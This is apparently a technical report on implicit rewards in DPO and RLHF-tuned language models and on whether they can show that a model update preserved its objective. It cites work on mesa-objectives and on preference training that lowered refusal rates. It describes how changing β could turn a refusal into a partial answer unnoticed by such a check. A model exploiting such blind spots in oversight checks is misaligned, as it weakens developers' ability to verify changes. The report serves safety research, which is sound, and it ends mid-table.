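# Implicit reward functions of preference-tuned language models as comparable objectives across versions

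## Preference tuning, reward models and the question of a model's objective

The implicit reward function of a language model scores each possible answer to a prompt. It compares the probability that the model gives the answer after tuning on human preferences with the probability that an earlier reference model gives it. The score is positive if tuning made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. The function is called implicit because nobody writes it down or trains it as a separate program. Researchers know it mainly from work on training methods, but it may also help developers check whether an update has changed a model's objective. They update language models often, and to make this check they need something that both versions have and that they can compare.

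### The probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("learn" and "-ing", say) from a fixed vocabulary. For any text so far, it outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary as the next one. To produce an answer, a program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of a whole answer as the product of these steps. With x for the prompt and y₁, …, yₘ for the tokens of the answer y,

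π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the US, and the three tokens of the answer "Washington, DC" have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The whole answer then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684. A long answer has a tiny probability even when every token is likely. For example, an answer of two hundred tokens at 0.8 each has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Researchers therefore usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

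The same calculation works for an answer that the model did not produce, so anyone with access to the token probabilities can compute how likely the model was to write a given text. There are too many possible answers to do this for all of them. Llama 3, a model family from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which makes more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible answers of a hundred tokens. A language model viewed as a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability is called a *policy*, usually written π.

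### From demonstrations to comparisons

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on preference tuning, gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The untuned Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

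*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, is the classic account of how to get from one to the other. The developers hired about 40 contractors as labellers and began with supervised tuning. The labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to make such answers more probable. The resulting model usually serves as the *reference model*, the fixed starting point for the later steps.

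Labellers next ranked between four and nine answers from the developers' models for each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs with a winner and a loser. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that developers moved from demonstrations to comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and because there is no single correct answer for qualities such as tone or politeness. Their running example is a real pair of answers from the PRISM dataset, in which a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advises the user to check recent sources. The user preferred the longer answer, but the label does not record the reason, which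 could have been the name, the caveat or the length.

Developers now often use other language models instead of people to rank answers, a shift that Lambert describes at length. Either way, each example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

### From comparisons to a reward

Preference data covers only the answers that were compared. To score new answers, developers train an *explicit reward model*, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took a supervised model with 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a score.

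The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference of their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. Say a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82 per cent of judgements will favour Ramaphosa. Put as odds, that is e¹·⁵, or about 4.5 to 1.

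Training works in the opposite direction, from judgements to rewards. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose Ramaphosa and 1.70 if the labeller chose Zuma, so an unexpected label changes the scores much more than an expected one.

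Adding 10 to both rewards would leave the prediction at 82 per cent. Liu and colleagues point out that paired comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own. Developers choose a zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, they shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of tuning methods, reports that reward models trained under different settings can also have very different output ranges. Raw scores from two reward models are therefore a poor basis for comparing what the models reward.

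The formula can also be read as a theory of why people disagree. Zeng and colleagues derive it by assuming that a judge perceives each answer's reward with an independent random error, drawn from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel. On that theory, two labellers who judge the presidential pair independently would agree about 70 per cent of the time. The labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another at a similar rate, 72.6 per cent. But people also disagree because they want different things, which a single reward function cannot represent. To see how much this mattered for their labellers, the InstructGPT team trained reward models on some groups and tested them on another. Accuracy fell only from 72.4 per cent on the labellers used for training to 69.6 per cent on the others. All of these labellers had come through the same hiring process, though, so the test shows little about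 the wider public.

### The penalised objective

After training a reward model, developers use it to train the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model produces answers to a new set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. For a long time, the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO).

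Pushing for reward alone goes wrong. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it saw in training, and a policy that moves far enough away will find answers that score well without being good. It may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers and lose its variety. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give both reasons for the standard remedy, a penalty for leaving the reference model. The full objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

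E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

averaged over prompts. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the answers that π produces, and π_ref is the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), summed over all answers y.

The KL divergence of the tuned model from the reference model is the average, over the tuned model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under the tuned model than under the reference model. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because the tuned model's probabilities weight the average.

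The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes a policy for moving away from the reference model. The table shows the objective for three policies on a prompt with only two possible answers. The answers have rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, as before, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half.

| Probability of the answer worth 2.0 | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.05 |
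|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as the reference model) | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.70 | 0.19 | 1.51 | 1.69 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.97 |

At β = 1 the middle policy does best, because always giving the better answer adds more to the divergence penalty than to the reward. At β = 0.05 the penalty hardly matters, and the policy that always gives the better answer does best. Values this small are used in practice. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* describes PPO runs with β = 0.05, and with β = 0.0325 for larger reward models, which allowed a weaker penalty.

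Real training never reaches the exact maximum, because finding it would require sums over all possible answers. Algorithms such as PPO estimate these sums from samples and stop at an approximation. The released model has moved towards the best policy for its reward model, but nobody knows precisely how far.

A model usually goes through this procedure more than once. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat it by collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, fitting a new reward model to them and tuning again. Preference tuning has also become one stage among several. Lambert describes current recipes that add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. Some recipes then train a single final model to match several specialised ones (nine for Kimi K3). Each step produces a new *version*,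 meaning one state of a model in a series of updates that may continue after release.

### What would have to stay the same

Developers use the reward model during training but deploy only the policy, a large set of parameters that turns text into token probabilities. No goal is written explicitly in these parameters. Developers selected them for scoring well on a reward, but that does not show whether they contain anything like that reward.

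In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. A trained network can similarly be a set of well-tuned rules of thumb that does no search. If it does run a search of its own, it has an internal objective, which they call a *mesa-objective* and which need not match the reward used in training.

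The *behavioural objective*, by contrast, is whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimise. Hubinger and colleagues define it more formally as the objective that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, even a brick, because a reward function that gives 1 for what the system in fact does and 0 for anything else always fits. Such an objective is useless for predicting what the system will do.

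Even behaviour that looks purposeful generally fits more than one objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that developers train to reach the door in a maze, where all the doors in training happen to be red. Its behaviour in training fits both "reach a door" and "reach something red". Only a maze with blue doors and some other red object would show which objective the agent has. If the developers retrained the agent and it still reached red doors every time, the retraining could nonetheless have replaced one objective with the other. Retraining could also change the agent's behaviour without changing its objective. For example, the agent may take shorter routes to the same goal as before.

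A language model's objective is harder to identify than that of the agent in the maze, because there is no short list of candidates to test. Inspecting the network may not reveal one, since a network need not have an internal objective and most have no known one. Hubinger and colleagues expected in 2019 that it would be hard to tell whether a network is an optimizer, because people can interpret networks only to a limited degree and "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. Comparing the rewards used in training does not help much either, since those describe what developers selected for, and a later version may owe its behaviour to several reward models and to stages that used none. It is therefore unclear what would have to stay the same for an updated model to count as having kept its objective.

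The implicit reward could fill this gap. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it with direct preference optimization, a method designed to simplify training by tuning a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They observed that the tuned network represents a reward as well as a policy. The reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the tuned model's probability for that answer and the reference model's. This could be useful for comparing versions because it assigns a number to every prompt and answer, as an explicit reward model does, and can be computed from the two models' probabilities alone. It is a behavioural objective, since it comes from outputs, and some researchers doubt that networks have objectives in any stronger sense. This report examines the proposal that an update has preserved a model's objective to the extent that the implicit rewards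 before and after it agree.

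## How a tuned model's probabilities define a reward

For any reward, reference model and value of β, exactly one policy maximises the penalised objective, and a short formula gives its probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues solved this formula for the reward, so a policy's probabilities can be used to calculate the reward for which that policy is best.

### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt x. Both parts of the objective, the reward and the KL divergence, are averages over the policy's answers, so they combine into

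E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

Lambert's textbook works through the next steps line by line. The trick is to build a new distribution from the reference model and the reward, then show that the objective measures how far the policy is from it. Multiply the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r(x, y)/β), which is large for answers with high rewards. The products do not generally add up to 1, so divide each by their sum,

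Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over all answers y.

This gives the distribution

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Solving this equation for r(x, y) and putting the result into the objective makes the reference model cancel, which leaves

objective = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimal policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the result in this form, assuming that Z(x) is finite, which is true whenever the rewards are bounded above.

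In the earlier two-answer example, the rewards were 2.0 and 0.5, and the reference model gave each answer a probability of one half. At β = 1, the best policy gives the better answer a probability of e² / (e² + e⁰·⁵), or about 0.82, so the policy in the earlier table that gave it 0.8 was almost optimal. At β = 0.05, the best policy gives the better answer odds of e³⁰ to 1, which is why the policy that always gave that answer did so well.

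Statistical physicists use the same formula, with energy in place of negative reward, and call Z(x) the *partition function*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an update of beliefs in which the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and π* is the posterior. On this view, preference tuning means choosing a target distribution and then approximating it, and either step can fail even if the other succeeds.

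### From probabilities back to a reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The log ratio on the right is the implicit reward, which is easy to compute as a sum over the answer's tokens. Z(x) is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible answer, but it has the same value for every answer to a given prompt.

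The table works through a prompt with three possible answers at β = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Tuned probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −ln 2 ≈ −0.69 |
| B | 0.25 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 1 | 0.5 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The products add up to Z = 2, and dividing by 2 gives the tuned probabilities. Each implicit reward is the original reward minus ln 2, which is log Z, so the differences between answers stay the same. B has a positive reward, yet tuning leaves its probability unchanged, because probabilities must add up to 1 and an answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z. The tuned model also gives A and B the same probability although B has the higher reward, so ranking the answers by reward requires comparing the tuned model's probabilities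 with the reference model's.

The shift does no harm when the data are comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))).

In the example, the predicted chance that a judge prefers C to B is σ(ln 2), or two thirds, with either set of rewards.

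Direct preference optimization replaces π* in this formula with the model in training, π. It then applies the same loss as for an explicit reward model. With y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))).

Training uses only four numbers per pair: the log-probabilities of both answers under the tuned model and the reference model. Each training step increases the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, with larger adjustments for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly.

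Training usually starts from a copy of the reference model, so every implicit reward is initially zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69, for every pair. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training makes the preferred answer 20 times as likely and the rejected one one-fifth as likely. The ratio between their probabilities has changed by a factor of 100, but the difference in implicit reward is only 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46, which corresponds to a 61 per cent chance of choosing the preferred answer. A difference of 1.5, as between the two answers about the South African president, would require the ratio to change by a factor of e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. Changes this large are possible because long answers have very small probabilities.

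### Exactly one reward of this form

Adding a number f(x) to the rewards of all answers to prompt x does not change the preferences they predict. It also leaves the best policy unchanged, because it multiplies every product in the formula, and therefore Z(x), by the same factor, which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues treat rewards that differ only by such a shift as equivalent. They prove that, for a given reference model and β, each set of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) for some policy π. The theorem assumes that β is positive and that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero.

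Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r in a set gives a reward of this form, equal to β times the log ratio for r's best policy. The new reward is equivalent to r because Z(x) depends only on the prompt.

Uniqueness follows from the fact that probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that policies π and π′ both give rewards in the same set. Then for some shift f(x),

β log(π′(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + f(x),

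so π′(y | x) = π(y | x) × exp(f(x)/β). Summing both sides over all answers gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) must be zero and the two policies are the same.

The theorem covers every reward function, including those that a particular network cannot express, and the policy it supplies may be just as hard to express. The assumption about the reference model is mild in theory, because a language model's final step gives every token a probability above zero. In practice, many of these probabilities are so small that the assumption offers little protection.

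Because probabilities must add up to 1, the implicit reward also has a fixed zero point. The average of exp(implicit reward/β) over the reference model's answers is always 1. The average implicit reward over the tuned model's answers is β times the tuned model's KL divergence from the reference model. In the three-answer example, this average is 0.25 × (−0.69) + 0.5 × 0.69, or 0.17. It is positive for every model that tuning changed, so a positive value shows only that the model changed.

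Substituting any model's implicit reward into the formula for the best policy makes Z(x) equal 1 and gives back the same model. Every tuned model is therefore the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, however its developers trained it. This reward may differ from the one they used in training.

### Models tuned by reinforcement learning

The derivation doesn't depend on the training algorithm. For the same reward, PPO with a KL penalty and direct preference optimization have the same target, π*. If a PPO run reached that target, the implicit reward would equal the reward model's score minus β log Z(x), and anyone with the probabilities of the tuned and reference models could recover the reward model's ranking of answers to the same prompt.

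This applies only if developers trained with the penalised objective, and often they did not. In the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, which covers work up to 2026, Lambert notes that the equivalence holds only with the KL penalty, and that developers are abandoning the penalty for models that work as agents. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement. Moonshot AI's training recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β = 0.

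The formula is undefined at β = 0 because it divides by β. As Korbak and colleagues explain, the best policy without a penalty puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. One can tell from such a policy which answer was best, but not how the others ranked. Real training stops long before this point, so one can still compute a log ratio and multiply it by a chosen number. The result shows which answers training made more likely, but its size has no fixed relation to the reward. That size need not be arbitrary, though. Lambert describes research showing that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model even without a penalty, because it trains on the model's own answers.

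Developers also change the objective in less obvious ways. For InstructGPT, they added a term that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text, to keep it from getting worse at standard language tasks. The best policy for the combined objective is no longer π*, so the implicit reward reflects both the labellers' preferences and this added term. In the first paper on tuning language models with human preferences, an automatic controller changed β during training. It raised β when the model had moved further from the reference model than a set target, and lowered it when the model was closer. It is unclear which β belongs in the formula for such a run.

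### When training stops short

Even with the right objective, training ends at some policy π other than π*. Its implicit reward then differs from the training reward, after allowing for the shift, by

β log(π(y | x) / π*(y | x)).

This error, averaged over the model's own answers, is β KL(π ‖ π*), which is exactly how far the model falls short of the best possible value of the objective. A model can come close to that value while its implicit reward is still far from the true reward. Suppose training in the three-answer example stops halfway, at probabilities of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. The objective has risen from 0.52 for the reference model to 0.65, out of a possible 0.69, so the model has made about three quarters of the possible gain. But the difference in implicit reward between C and A is only ln 2, half of the true ln 4. Someone who compared this model with a fully trained one might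 conclude that the two had different objectives, when they had trained on the same reward for different lengths of time.

Errors can be much larger on answers that the model rarely gives. Suppose the best policy gives an answer once in a million times and the trained model gives it once in a trillion. The implicit reward for that answer is 13.8β too low, but the error lowers the objective by only about a millionth of β. Reinforcement learning therefore does almost nothing to correct the implicit reward of rare answers, including harmful ones that a developer might most want to check.

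Sometimes training cannot reach π* because the network cannot represent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case for tasks where answers are either right or wrong. As β shrinks, the ideal policy approaches the reference model with all wrong answers filtered out, so right answers keep their relative probabilities and all get the same implicit reward. The paper predicts that if the network cannot represent this filtered model, training with a small β will push it towards giving a few right answers over and over. The implicit reward would then rank some right answers far above others, even though they all earned the same training reward.

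Another weakness of direct preference optimization is that its loss covers only the answers in the preference data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Online Data* that the method is equivalent to reinforcement learning only if the implicit reward is right for every prompt and answer, which is unrealistic. Training can at best make the reward accurate on average for answers like those in the data.

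Their counterexample has three answers, of which the reference model can produce only two. Suppose that β = 1, that the reward's zero point is set so that Z = 1, and that the implicit reward is too low by 0.05 for both of these answers. Their probabilities then add up to e⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.95, and the remaining 5 per cent goes to the third answer. The KL divergence from the reference model is therefore infinite, which makes the objective as bad as possible even though the error on the data is small. A real reference model would give the third answer a tiny probability instead of zero. If that probability were 10⁻²⁰, the divergence would be finite, but the third answer, which no judge had compared with any other, would have an implicit reward of about 43.

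Reinforcement learning is less prone to this problem because it measures the penalty on the model's own answers. Song and colleagues prove that if a reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the KL divergence of the resulting policy is at most 2R/β. They also tested a hybrid method that adds such a penalty to direct preference optimization. In summarising Reddit posts, the hybrid reduced the divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Its summaries also had a higher win rate with GPT-4 as judge.

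In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that preference training can shift probability to the wrong answers. They trained small models on a single prompt to prefer one single-word answer over another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and that of "Yes" rose. The loss still went down because the probability of "Never" fell by a larger factor. The implicit reward of "No", measured relative to the original model, dropped to about −4.4β. It was still higher than the reward of "Never", but lower than that of "Yes", which has the opposite meaning. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals when given unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

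The preferred answer can lose probability even at the exact optimum, if its reward is below β log Z(x), so a fall does not prove that tuning failed. Song and colleagues point out that when the data contain only mediocre answers, both answers in a pair should become less likely as the model shifts towards better ones. But that cannot explain why training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" should make "Yes" more likely.

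### Methods without a reference model

Some methods leave out the reference model altogether. The best known is SimPO, short for simple preference optimization, which trains on the reward

(β / |y|) × log π(y | x),

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The loss also requires the preferred answer's reward to exceed the rejected one's by a fixed margin.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show where a reward of this kind comes from by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over answers. The same steps as before give a best policy proportional to exp(r(x, y)/β) and a reward of β log π(y | x) plus a term that cancels in comparisons. The uniqueness proof still applies. Dividing by length and adding a margin do not follow from this derivation, and Çağatan and Akgün describe both as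 practical fixes. Dividing by length can reverse a ranking. An answer of 10 tokens with probability 10⁻⁴ scores −0.92β, while one of 100 tokens with probability 10⁻³⁰ scores −0.69β, so the far less likely answer gets the higher reward.

If differences in length are ignored, an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference model that gives every answer the same probability. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) illustrates the consequence with two equally long actions that win comparisons equally often. Training on these comparisons without a reference model gives each action a probability of 0.5, even if the teacher model that the developers want to imitate chooses them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With the teacher as the reference model, training on the same comparisons would keep the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1.

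A reward computed with a reference model therefore measures what preference tuning changed, while one computed without it measures what the model now tends to write, including the habits it acquired before tuning. In the three-answer example, training with an entropy bonus on the same rewards would give probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, whose logarithms differ by the correct amounts. But applying the reference-free formula to the model in the table, whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, would wrongly give A and B equal rewards. Recovering the training reward from a model's probabilities requires knowing which method produced the model.

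A reward without a reference model has the advantage of ranking answers by how likely the model is to generate them, apart from the adjustment for length. A reward with a reference model can rank them differently. Suppose the reference model is eight times as likely to give the rejected answer as the preferred one, and tuning reduces this to four times. The implicit reward now ranks the preferred answer higher, but the tuned model is still four times as likely to give the rejected one.

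The reference model also affects how stable training is. Çağatan and Akgün used reinforcement learning to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. With a KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With an entropy bonus, the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models were stable only at a tenth of that rate, and the 2.8-billion model ended up no better than before tuning, even at a twentieth of that rate. They ran each configuration only once, so some of the difference between sizes may be chance. They attribute the greater stability under a KL penalty to the way the penalty grows as the model moves away from its starting point, which pulls the model back in a way an entropy bonus does not.

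## When two versions have the same implicit reward

A model's implicit reward depends on the model itself, its reference model and β. An update may change any of these, and what it means for two versions to have the same implicit reward depends on which ones stay fixed. Below, π₁ and π₂ are the policies of versions 1 and 2, and two rewards count as the same if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

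### The same reference model and β

If the versions share a reference model and β, the difference between their implicit rewards is

β log(π₂(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − β log(π₁(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = β log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)).

The reference model cancels. If the two rewards are the same, the right-hand side equals some shift f(x) for every answer, so π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) × exp(f(x)/β). As in the proof of the uniqueness theorem, f(x) must be zero, so the two policies are identical.

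Under this criterion, every change in behaviour is a change in objective. Suppose an update to the tuned model from the three-answer example changes its probabilities for A, B and C from 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. At β = 1, C's lead over A in implicit reward grows from ln 4 (1.39) to ln 6 (1.79). The developers may have wanted a stronger preference for C, or they may only have trained for longer on the same data, but the objective counts as changed either way. It would also count as changed if the update had only made the model use more bullet points.

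The condition for having the same implicit reward is stricter still for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) whose Think variants do this. During reinforcement learning, these variants wrote more than 10,000 tokens per prompt on average. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the reasoning and the answer together. The probability of the answer alone is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, which nobody can calculate. Two versions could give each answer with the same probability and still have different implicit rewards because they word their reasoning differently.

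The cancellation is useful in practice because one needs only the two versions and β to find how the implicit reward changed. Using the wrong reference model would make both rewards wrong, but the difference between them would still be right. In the example, a reference model that gave all three answers the same probability would put C's lead over A at ln 2 before the update and ln 3 after it, instead of ln 4 and ln 6, but the lead would still grow by ln 1.5.

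But the cancellation also means that the implicit reward adds nothing to a direct comparison of the two policies. The difference β log(π₂/π₁) is the implicit reward of version 2 with version 1 as its reference model. Its average over version 2's answers is β times the KL divergence of version 2 from version 1, an ordinary measure of how much behaviour has changed. "Same objective" can mean something other than "same behaviour" only if the versions differ in β or in their reference model, or if the criterion tolerates small differences.

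### Different values of β

Suppose developers tune both versions from the same reference model, version 1 with a penalty of strength β₁ and version 2 with β₂. Their implicit rewards are the same if

β₂ log(π₂(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = β₁ log(π₁(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + f(x).

Dividing by β₂, writing k for β₁/β₂ and taking exponentials gives

π₂(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)¹⁻ᵏ × π₁(y | x)ᵏ,

where ∝ means that one must still divide the right-hand side by its sum over all answers. The shift f(x) does this job. If k is 0, version 2 is the reference model, and if k is 1, it is version 1. Values in between give a compromise, and values above 1 continue past version 1 in the direction that tuning took.

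In the three-answer example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and version 1 is tuned with β₁ = 1. Version 2 halves β to ½, which makes k equal to 2, so each answer's weight is version 1's probability squared, divided by the reference model's. The weights are 0.125, 0.25 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11. Version 2's implicit rewards are −0.85, −0.16 and 0.53. Each is 0.16 lower than version 1's, so the rewards are the same up to a shift. But the two versions behave quite differently, with C's probability rising from 0.5 to 0.73 and B going from as likely as A to twice as likely.

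Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove that the best policies for one reward at different values of β are all mixtures of this kind. They use this result to imitate models without training them. Their method, DeRa, runs both the reference model and one tuned model. At each token, it mixes the two models' raw scores for the next token with weights 1 − k and k, then samples from the result.

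They tried this with Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, by asking for instructions on making a fake credit card. At k = 0, the reference model alone, it listed steps. At k = 1/6 it refused to condone crime but offered a general overview, and at k = 1, the tuned model, it advised strongly against the idea. At k = 10 it objected even more strongly, but the text began to lose coherence. In theory, all the tuned models on this scale have the same implicit reward, each at its own β. A developer who made β six times larger could therefore turn a warning into a partial answer without changing the reward. If β is free to vary, the criterion can miss changes like this, which a safety check should catch.

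The theory applies to the exact mixture, which DeRa only approximates. The exact mixture divides by a sum over whole answers, while DeRa divides by a sum over the vocabulary at every token. This can make a large difference. Suppose an answer starts with token a or token b, each with probability 0.5 under both models. After b, the answer ends. After a, it continues with c or d, to which the reference model gives equal probabilities and the tuned model gives 0.9 and 0.1. At k = 2, the exact mixture starts with a 62 per cent of the time, because one of the continuations has a high reward. DeRa starts with a only 50 per cent of the time, because both models give a and b equal probabilities and DeRa doesn't take later tokens into account. If the tuned model's β was 1, the reward of "a c" exceeds that of "b" by 0.59 in the exact mixture but by 0.34 in DeRa's. The reward difference between "a c"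 and "a d" is the same in both.

Even so, Liu, Guo and colleagues found that DeRa's models behaved very similarly to models they had retrained from scratch at the corresponding β. This suggests that real training roughly follows the mixture formula, although models can behave alike on average and still give very different probabilities to particular answers. Zhu, Xie and colleagues later trained a model towards such a mixture instead of calculating it at every token (*Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, 2025). Their version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, used 55 per cent fewer tokens than the original without loss of performance. DeepScaleR-1.5B, an existing tuned version of the same model, used 34 per cent fewer.

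Even when the values of β are unknown, one can test whether the two log ratios are proportional, up to a shift. If they aren't, no constant values of β will make the implicit rewards the same. If they are, the developers may have used the same reward with a different penalty, or scaled the reward and kept the same penalty.

### Different reference models

An update often starts from a new reference model, perhaps one with fresher knowledge or better supervised tuning. If β stays fixed and both versions are the best policies for the same reward, their formulas give

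π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ∝ π_ref,₂(y | x) / π_ref,₁(y | x).

If two tuned versions have the same implicit reward, they should differ from each other in the same way as their reference models do. Any other difference means the implicit reward has changed.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one with a caveat and one without, and the reward favours the caveat by enough for tuning to multiply its odds by four. If the old reference model includes the caveat 10 per cent of the time, the tuned model includes it 31 per cent of the time. If the new reference model includes it 50 per cent of the time, tuning with the same reward raises this to 80 per cent. Users would notice far more caveats in the new version, even though the implicit reward was the same.

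The developers could instead try to hold the rate at 31 per cent. Tuning would then have to make the caveat less likely than it is under the new reference model, so the implicit reward would be higher for the answer without it, by 0.81β. Keeping the behaviour the same would therefore reverse which answer has the higher implicit reward. A match between implicit rewards across reference models indicates that tuning pushed both versions in the same direction, but they may still behave differently.

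### One policy with three origins

Each kind of update can lead to the same policy. Let r be the reward in the three-answer example, which is 0 for A, ln 2 for B and ln 4 for C. Version 1 came from the original reference model with reward r and β = 1. The table shows three ways to get a version 2 that gives A, B and C with probabilities 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11.

| Reference probabilities of A, B and C | Reward | β | Reference probability × exp(reward/β) | What changed since version 1 |
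|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | r | ½ | 0.5, 1, 4 | The penalty is half as strong |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 2r | 1 | 0.5, 1, 4 | The reward has doubled |
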